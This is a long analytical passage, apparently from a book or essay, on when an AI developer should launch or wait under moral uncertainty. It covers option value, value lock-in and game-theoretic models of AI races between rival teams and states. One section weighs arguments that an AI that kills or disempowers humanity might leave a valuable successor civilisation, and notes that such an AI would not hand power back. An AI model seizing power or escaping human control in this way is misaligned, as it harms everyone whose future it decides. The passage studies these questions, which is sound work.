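Several of the developer's procedures favoured waiting as a compromise. A separate argument for waiting is that nobody may be able to undo a launch if the end turns out to be bad, whereas if she waits and the end turns out to be good, she or a later generation can still launch. Doubt about values would then be a reason to wait even if safety research made no progress in the meantime.

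Suppose the launch is certain to work as planned, and the only doubt is whether the future it brings is a good one. The developer thinks it is good, worth +1, with probability 0.6, and bad, worth −1, with probability 0.4. Never launching is worth 0. Launching now is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If she waits until she knows whether the end is good, and launches only if it is, her expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, minus the value lost by delaying. So waiting is better than launching now if delaying loses less than 0.4, the expected loss she avoids by not launching in the bad case.

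The same doubt is also a reason against renouncing. If she thought the end only 40% likely to be good, launching now would be worth −0.2 and renouncing 0, but waiting would be worth 0.4 minus the loss from delay. Learning more is most valuable to someone who thinks the end is equally likely to be good or bad. A developer who is 95% sure that the end is good can expect 0.9 from launching now and at most 0.95 from waiting.

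Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. People who leave a valley alone can still dam it later, but they can't undo the damming, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to leave it alone for now. This is true even for people who don't dislike risk.

### Learning too little, or losing the chance

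The figure of 0.6 assumes that waiting settles the question and that the developer can still launch afterwards. Suppose reflection gives the right verdict with probability r, whether the end is good or bad, and she launches only if the verdict is favourable. Waiting is then worth 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r), or r − 0.4, before the cost of delay. If she might lose the ability to launch while waiting, and nothing would replace the launch, this value falls in proportion to the probability of that loss.

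| Reflection gives the right verdict | Launch certain to remain possible | 75% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 60% of the time | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Launching now is worth 0.20, so no value in the bottom row is higher. If the verdict is right only 60% of the time, an unfavourable one leaves her evenly divided, and a less reliable one shouldn't change her mind.

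The example also makes the bad end exactly as bad as the good end is good. If the bad end were ten times as bad, she should not launch now, and a favourable verdict would justify launching later only if verdicts were right at least 87% of the time.

But if she could undo the launch, she would have much less reason to wait. She could launch, see what the future was like, and stop if it was bad. That would give her the same 0.6, minus whatever harm the trial did.

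### Survival and the long reflection

Bostrom applied this reasoning to human survival in a 2013 paper on existential risk. He argued that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so there may be great value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what matters and steer towards it. Extinction would permanently destroy that ability. Even someone who doubts that the human future will be good has some reason to prevent extinction, because survivors could learn more and change course.

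In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and then enter a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irrevocable. Stein reports in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* compares present values to molten glass that we should keep from setting, because later generations will probably have more insight than we do.

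Ord puts safety before reflection. This order matters because a society that stops to think while its yearly risk of catastrophe stays high may not survive to use what it learns. Later generations may also fail to correct a bad future, since the futures that most need correcting are likely to have cruel or careless rulers, who are the least likely to correct them. Survival therefore has a large option value only if the people who end up with the choice are fairly wise and decent.

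### Settlements that nobody can undo

Extinction is the clearest irreversible outcome, but a successful launch could also fix the future permanently. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

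*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant state might use AGI to entrench a constitution. The state would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give it authority over the machines that serve as police and army. The state would also store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. This would be similar to Americans being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

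Rulers who did not age could keep power indefinitely, and a regime that designed its citizens to approve of it would not need to watch them. This kind of lock-in can happen even when change is possible, because the people in charge may never want to change course. Forethought expects events this century to account for about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be, mostly through developments other than extinction or a loss of control to AI.

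Since a successful launch can have permanent results, doubt about values also affects what to do afterwards. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement of space, which contains almost all the resources anyone will ever use. A country that seized them early could turn a temporary lead into lasting superiority. A developer could in principle use AI to cure diseases while holding off on expansion into space, which would preserve much of the option value without delaying treatment for patients.

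### The case against waiting

On several moral views, delay harms people. On a person-affecting view, the prize shrinks as the people who would have enjoyed it die. At the death rate of 2.5% a year used earlier, the developer should wait at most 44 years, even for certain knowledge, because by then the 0.6 has shrunk to 0.2. If the verdict would be right only 80% of the time, the limit is 28 years. On the impersonal view, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, centuries of reflection would be reasonable, and the developer could wait about 1,100 years for certain knowledge. Theories that give priority to the worst off, or that include a duty to rescue the dying, strengthen the case against a long wait.

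Later generations may also not know better. The usual evidence that they will is the end of slavery, the spread of democracy and the improved position of women. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that these look like progress but finds them weak evidence about the future. We judge the past by modern values, so history seems to have moved towards the right ones. If the industrial revolution had started in China, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now be equally confident in less liberal views.

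Past reforms also depended heavily on people who could organise and protest on their own behalf. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do that. Neither can people who don't exist yet, and a company might design digital minds that never complain. If protest drove most of the progress so far, we have little reason to expect similar progress in how these groups are treated.

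More time to think may even increase disagreement, because small differences in starting values can grow as people reason further from them. People now agree on the value of health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure alone and someone who values achievement may want very different futures. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, but Forethought doubts that this would bring people with different starting values to the same answer.

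Even if somebody works out the right moral answer, people may ignore it. You might suspect that, after thousands of years of moral reflection, you would no longer think your partner's interests deserve special weight, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present. Politicians likewise tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them carry it out. In the developer's calculation, r therefore has to be the chance that whoever is in charge reaches the right verdict and acts on it, which is lower than the chance that somebody works it out.

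*Convergence and Compromise* presents bargaining as more promising. If some people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and others want to fill the remaining galaxies with happy minds, both can have nearly everything they want without agreeing about ethics. So a delay could be useful even if nobody changed their mind, provided people used it to set up fair ways of trading. Fair trade is easier to achieve than moral agreement, though it fails if one side can take everything.

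A rival may also launch first. If the rival would launch the same system without reflecting, the result is still worth 0.2 on average, so the developer loses little by waiting. But if she values the rival's launch at −0.5 because she fears its aims, waiting for certain knowledge beats launching now only if the rival has less than a 36% chance of launching first. Even if no single developer wins, everyone may lose control of the decision. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes a takeover by an undying power from competition that gradually makes the fittest values the most common. A pause on AI would not stop that competition, and the values it favours need not be good.

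Finally, a delay can become a permanent ban. Ord counts a world that permanently gives up technological progress as a possible existential catastrophe, since some natural disaster would eventually destroy it. A permanent ban closes off options as surely as a launch does. A society obsessed with avoiding moral mistakes might also lose the openness it needs to learn from them.

### If AI successors would have lives of value

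The impersonal case for delay usually assumes that if AI destroys humanity, almost all of the future's value would be lost, but some utilitarians deny this. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave an empty planet, whereas an AI that killed or disempowered humans would probably build its own civilisation. Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so if the AIs had good lives, the long-term loss might be small, though the death of everyone now alive would still be terrible. On this argument, people who treat the two disasters alike favour humans over other beings that can be happy or suffer.

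The remaining consideration is mainly the trade-off for existing people that the timing models describe, which can favour speed when the risk is low. If a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, about 680 million people, or 8% of the world's population, would still die during the pause, and a successful AI might have saved many of them.

Critics reply that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. The AIs might not be conscious, and a system can behave as if it had preferences without anything mattering to it. Even if they were conscious, they might care about things that seem worthless to us, whereas our grandchildren will share our genes and much of our culture. Some critics add that each generation inherits obligations from the last and has no right to give its successors' inheritance to machines.

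Defenders answer that AI systems learn from human writing, so they may resemble us more than critics expect. They also note that many people who worry about AI hold that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, a view that makes conscious AI fairly likely. Since an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, they think we should suspend judgement.

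Someone unsure whether a future run by AI would be better than a human one has a reason to keep the choice open. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, while the human future is worth 1. In the long run, an AI takeover then has the same expected value as permanent human control. If humans instead stayed in charge until they knew which future was better, and handed over only if it was the AI one, the expected value would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. An AI that had seized power would be unlikely to hand it back if the human future turned out to be better.

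This reply assumes that humans would be willing to hand over everything, which is doubtful. If they never would, the expected value falls back to 1. But humans could create good AI lives by making room for AI minds, without handing over everything or dying out. The argument about successors weakens the claim that an AI takeover would waste almost the entire future, but it gives much less support to risking a takeover before anyone knows what the successors would be like.

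Moral uncertainty also affects how irreversible extinction is. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If such civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less to the long-term future than it first appears, although it matters just as much to the people who would die.

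### Surviving without flourishing

Avoiding catastrophe might not bring a very good future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible if we survive would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

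The 10% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend it in *No Easy Eutopia* by listing mistakes that could ruin a rich and peaceful world. People might mistreat digital minds, keep the population far too small, or pursue pleasure when achievement is what matters. A single such mistake could lose most of the value, so the paper suggests multiplying separate factors instead of adding them. If a future's value is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03.

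Such a future need not be bleak. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world, with all the harm removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. On this scale, a future is worth 10% of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction.

Taken at face value, this could justify enormous risks. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if they are right, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. But a developer can't use this to defend an ordinary launch. If her launch had an 80% chance of leading to a future 10% as good as the best one, its expected value would be 8%, less than that of reaching the same future safely. She would have to show that launching now makes a near-best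 future much more likely, and few people can describe such a future. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

He therefore recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views and careful ways of making big decisions. This supports waiting, but only if society uses the time to build the institutions it would need for this.

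Moral uncertainty doesn't always favour the safer option. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which has a 90% chance of a comfortable but limited utopia and a 5% chance of extinction, with a bold one, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The decision-maker is unsure between theories that put a ceiling on how good, or how bad, the future can be and theories that don't. One way of comparing these theories favours the safe option overwhelmingly, another favours it slightly, and a third favours the bold one.

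### Whether general intelligence is worth creating

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether general intelligence, which developers are trying to build, is good for the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy itself. Small bodies and varied diets helped animals survive mass extinctions, but Klotz finds no sign that intelligence did. He infers that even a well-aligned AGI could be dangerous, because the ability to change the world tends to exceed the ability to predict the results.

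The evolutionary comparison is weak. Klotz compares one species with whole lineages, such as sharks and horseshoe crabs, that have survived while individual species within them died out. Many unintelligent lineages have also died out, and humans are his only example of general intelligence. As he acknowledges, intelligence is also the only trait that could let a species deflect an asteroid. It also makes possible goods, such as understanding and friendship, that are unrelated to how long a species lasts.

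Klotz concludes that the people building AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable, and he does not call for prohibiting it. His demand is reasonable, but his argument gives them little reason to wait for better evidence of the kind he uses. He says that another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence that intelligence is an advantage, and no practical delay could last that long. A delay could help with his other worry, that developers may create conscious beings who suffer, because researchers can study that in years or decades.

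### When doubt favours waiting

Doubt about values favours waiting if the launch is hard to reverse, the delay is likely to teach people something they will act on, and the chance to launch will probably survive. The gain from waiting must also outweigh the harm from delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would lead to the right decision 75% of the time and leave an 80% chance that launching was still possible. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 78% of people would survive the pause. If the later decision has an expected value of 0.35 before these losses, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.78, or about 0.22, barely more than the 0.20 from launching now. On the impersonal view, where the delay itself does almost no harm, waiting is worth about 0.28.

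The same pause would be worse than launching now if nobody used those ten years to study the question, if the people in charge had already made up their minds, or if a rival with much worse aims would probably act first. In these cases, the developer's deep uncertainty doesn't give her a reason to wait. She would need some other reason, such as the danger of the launch itself or the rights of the people it puts at risk.

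When the conditions hold, they support a delay that can be ended. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A ban that expires unless governments renew it preserves the choice better than a permanent ban, as long as governments must consider what they have learned before renewing it.

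## How a race leads rivals to accept more risk

A developer with no competitors can weigh the danger of launching against the drawbacks of waiting and pick the best date. In a race, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, and they may all end up taking more risk than any of them wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, helps explain how. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

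### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

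A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

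se/µ = 1/n, which means s = µ/(en).

If this number is above 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
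|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can hardly win without cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead by Δ sets its safety at Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by only 0.1 takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 90%.

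Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When µ is 5, capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If each team also knows only its own capability, the danger at e = 0.5 is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The highest figures come from setting e = 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That is hard to believe if the disaster would kill everyone, including the team. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger when nobody knows either team's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams or merging them into joint projects.

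### The prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing in this form, with two states each deciding whether to race, and then argues against it.

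| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by racing, whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. The payoffs are assumed, so the table can't show whether the real race has this structure.

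In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when a race would lead rivals to accept more risk. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less effort on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

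A country that accelerates alone gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both accelerate and one where both keep to the baseline pace. Both countries prefer the baseline, and neither has a reason to leave it as long as the other stays.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The extra gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

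| Cost of catastrophe | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| c = 40 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 20 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a coordination game. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, but a country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by only 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of 16. It also bears the loss from catastrophe, c, for certain, so mutual restraint is stable if c exceeds 16.

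Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than 16/c. That threshold is 40% when c is 40 and 10% when c is 160, so a country needs less trust in its rival to justify holding back when the catastrophe would be worse.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. For the prisoner's dilemma in the top row, we can suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and that both paces are equally profitable until then. A country that breaks the truce gets its extra 16 only if AGI arrives that year, before the rival reacts, so cheating gains it 1.6 on average. It loses 10 because both countries accelerate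 from then on. The truce therefore holds, provided each country can see what the other is doing. If the yearly chance were above 62.5%, a country would gain more than it loses by cheating, which suggests that restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI seems imminent.

Repeated play doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, with mutual sabotage as the equilibrium. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

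Abraham and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that a second racing country adds nothing to the danger. Under that assumption, if one country is already accelerating, the other loses c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. Suppose instead that the loss is 40 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 4 and joining in is worth 0, so each country should hold back whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the game.

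### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

One might expect even fierce rivals to become careful if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In this model, most recently revised in May 2026, two players are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and the first to deploy wins a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The two positions are worth:

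- Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: −(1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better if V is greater than I/π, however large D is. The leader expects a positive payoff only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a loss.

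Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A player deploys once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. With a prize of 30, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20, so the player leads. If D rises to 1,000, the suicide region grows and runs from 12.5 to 262.5. (Tan's printed condition for the region doesn't follow from these formulas, which imply that it exists for any D above zero if the winner takes everything.)

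Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, because its rival also fears retaliation. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to refrain. In the AGI race, a player who waits is still at risk if its rival launches an AGI.

But the catastrophe cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy, and at the same level of risk. Suppose the rival deploys with probability r if the player holds back, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting then costs r(1 − π)D on average, and deploying is better only if V is greater than

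[I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D]/π.

The table gives this threshold for several values of r and D.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

A large enough catastrophe still deters even if the rival is 90% likely to go ahead. It also deters if holding back only gives the rival time to be more careful. If the rival would deploy later, at a 10% risk instead of 20%, the threshold with D at 100 rises from 12.5 to 25. This is a natural case to consider because π in Tan's formula increases with the time spent on safety research. The conclusion that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference therefore depends on the belief that one's own restraint can't change the total risk.

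The size of the catastrophe, D, also matters when players differ in how careful they are. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 75%, a larger D is a reason to launch sooner. With D at 100, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and with D at 1,000 the player would launch even for a worthless prize. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". By the same arithmetic, the less careful player should hold back, but each player may believe it is the more careful one.

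This is partly why Tan doubts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that falls far short of killing everyone, would slow the race. Such a disaster would persuade the players that D is larger. On Tan's assumptions, a larger D would not change what they do, or would speed them up if each trusts itself more than its rival. Under the table above, a larger D could slow them down if either thinks the other might also stop.

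### Liability and sharing the prize

One of the two remedies Tan proposes is to make the leader alone pay for launching an unsafe system. A liability of P raises the deployment threshold to [I + (1 − π)P]/π, because the follower doesn't share it. A planner who adds up both players' payoffs would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and so would set the threshold at [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, or 62.5 in the example. A liability of 2D produces this threshold.

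Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so the developer would have to put up the money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Under the formula, by contrast, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be misaligned. If forfeiture is certain, losing 40 has the same effect in the example as a liability of 200. Either sum would be impossibly large for a real risk of extinction. Tan accepts this and expects the scheme to work best for smaller disasters, though any liability would help a little.

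The figure of 2D is also based on the number of players rather than the number of victims. A planner who counted the billions of people outside the race would set a much higher threshold.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a share S of V, the threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. In the example, a share of 40% raises the threshold to 62.5, which matches the planner's. If D is 1,000, matching the planner's threshold requires a share of about 49%. At 50%, coming first brings no advantage, and each player would rather let the other pay for the launch. In 2020, AI policy researchers proposed a similar "windfall clause", a commitment by AI developers to share extreme profits.

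A company can bind itself to share its profits because courts can enforce the promise. In the model, however, the winner gains complete military and economic dominance, and it is harder to see who would enforce such a promise against it. Sharing works better if the winner's advantage is large but limited, although rivals then have less reason to race.

Monitoring could support both remedies, but it can also make a race more dangerous. Tan expects that a leader who can see that its rival is years behind will take its time, but that a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger. The truces described by Abraham and colleagues, however, depend on knowing how rivals behave. Inspectors could support such truces more safely if they could confirm that a country isn't accelerating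 without revealing how advanced it is.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

Some critics of the arms-race argument deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In one version of their case, a side that wins the race with an aligned AI gains W, the other side loses the same amount, and a catastrophe costs each side D. If nobody builds the AI, nothing changes. Let q be the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building the AI is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if

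q < W/(W + D).

Below a certain risk of catastrophe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but above it each side wants to hold back if the other does. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Several leading developers have put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a mutual halt could be stable.

This threshold is the break-even risk described earlier, for a choice between launching and never launching. It was 97% on Bostrom's simplest assumptions about longer lives. With a threshold that high, if a rival's aligned AI would extend everyone's lives as much as one's own would, both sides would prefer even an all-out race to no AI, and there would be no dilemma. The threshold is about 5% on Jones's assumptions for a cautious person (γ = 2) who gains wealth but no extra years of life. Whether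 rivals want to stop the race therefore depends on how they value the end, which the game takes as given.

How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how confident a side must be that its rival will halt before it halts too. Suppose a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the risk of one is 20%, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the required likelihood rises to 80%. People who dread a rival's victory can therefore agree that everyone should stop and still be unwilling to stop first.

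Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising their table. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. This change alone leaves the dilemma intact, since a state that holds back while the other races still gets 0. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. Each state then does best by holding back if the other does.

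Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The revised numbers only summarise Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's judgements, and the crucial judgement is that a state does better when both hold back than when it races alone. Their argument could go further, since they mention that extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

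### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing starts from the claim that the first state to control superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was therefore at stake. An authoritarian state with such power could abolish elections at home and abroad, and might use AI to entrench itself permanently. Losing the race might then be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

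The idea has had influence in Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan.

Advocates add that speed need not make the technology less safe, because researchers can study advanced systems, and get help from them, only once they exist. Bostrom gives the same reason for building quickly. If AI also speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow very large, which makes it more important to be ahead at the start.

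The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race, according to the editors' summary in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, and that such a race would shorten this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires states to be open with each other while racing, but a state that is trying to win has good reasons for secrecy.

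### The case against racing

Much of the case for racing depends on superintelligence giving the winner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require military capability to jump very quickly, because otherwise other states could keep pace or interfere. The new technology would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

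The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. Kreps and colleagues, who edited the collection that includes his chapter, summarise him as arguing that nobody could test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence in realistic conditions, and that a defender could respond with decoys and other delivery systems. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still attack to prevent it.

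A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being many steps ahead of rivals rather than one. They cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while stopping the best-resourced state hackers takes level five. A rival that can steal a model can quickly catch up. By making domination less likely, theft could reduce the prize for leading. It could also increase the risk, because a smaller lead makes the leader less careful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

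Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that expects a project to destroy its ability to defend itself has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres first. It would hold off only if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, which could destroy the democracy the race was meant to defend.

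Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify a weakness in the claim that speed helps safety. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a test goes badly. If a race makes progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. And some precautions, such as passing laws or negotiating an agreement to prevent war, depend on political processes that better AI can't speed up much.

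These arguments make racing look like a bad choice for a state whose rival might hold back, and racing makes the rival less likely to hold back by giving it a reason to race too. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think that the United States and China were yet in a full race to AGI. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that situation unrealistic, but many advocates of racing think it is the current one. The claim that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on the rival being open to influence, as does the deterrent effect of a larger catastrophe in Tan's model.

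### What a developer would still have to justify

In the example with two teams at full enmity who don't know their capabilities, each team has a 25% chance of success, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of success with no risk of disaster. The equilibrium is therefore worse for both teams by their own standards, but neither would gain by becoming more careful alone. A developer could cite this result to describe the pressure it is under.

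To justify the risk in this way, the developer would have to defend the payoffs as well. A team that cuts its safety to 50% because it hates its rival is choosing rationally, given what it wants, but hatred isn't a good reason to endanger anyone. The fear of permanent tyranny is a much better reason, if the evidence supports it. The developer would also need grounds for its estimate of what the rival will do. In the model with a 20% risk and a loss of 1,000 from catastrophe, lowering that estimate from certainty to 90% triples the prize needed to make launching worthwhile.

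These models also count payoffs only for the racers, who are two states or a handful of teams. Even Tan's planner adds up only the two players' losses. For people who would benefit equally whoever won, the race between the two hostile teams turns a safe success into an even chance of disaster. An equilibrium among the racers can't show that these people have no complaint, because what happens to them doesn't affect the result.

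## The argument that someone worse will do it otherwise

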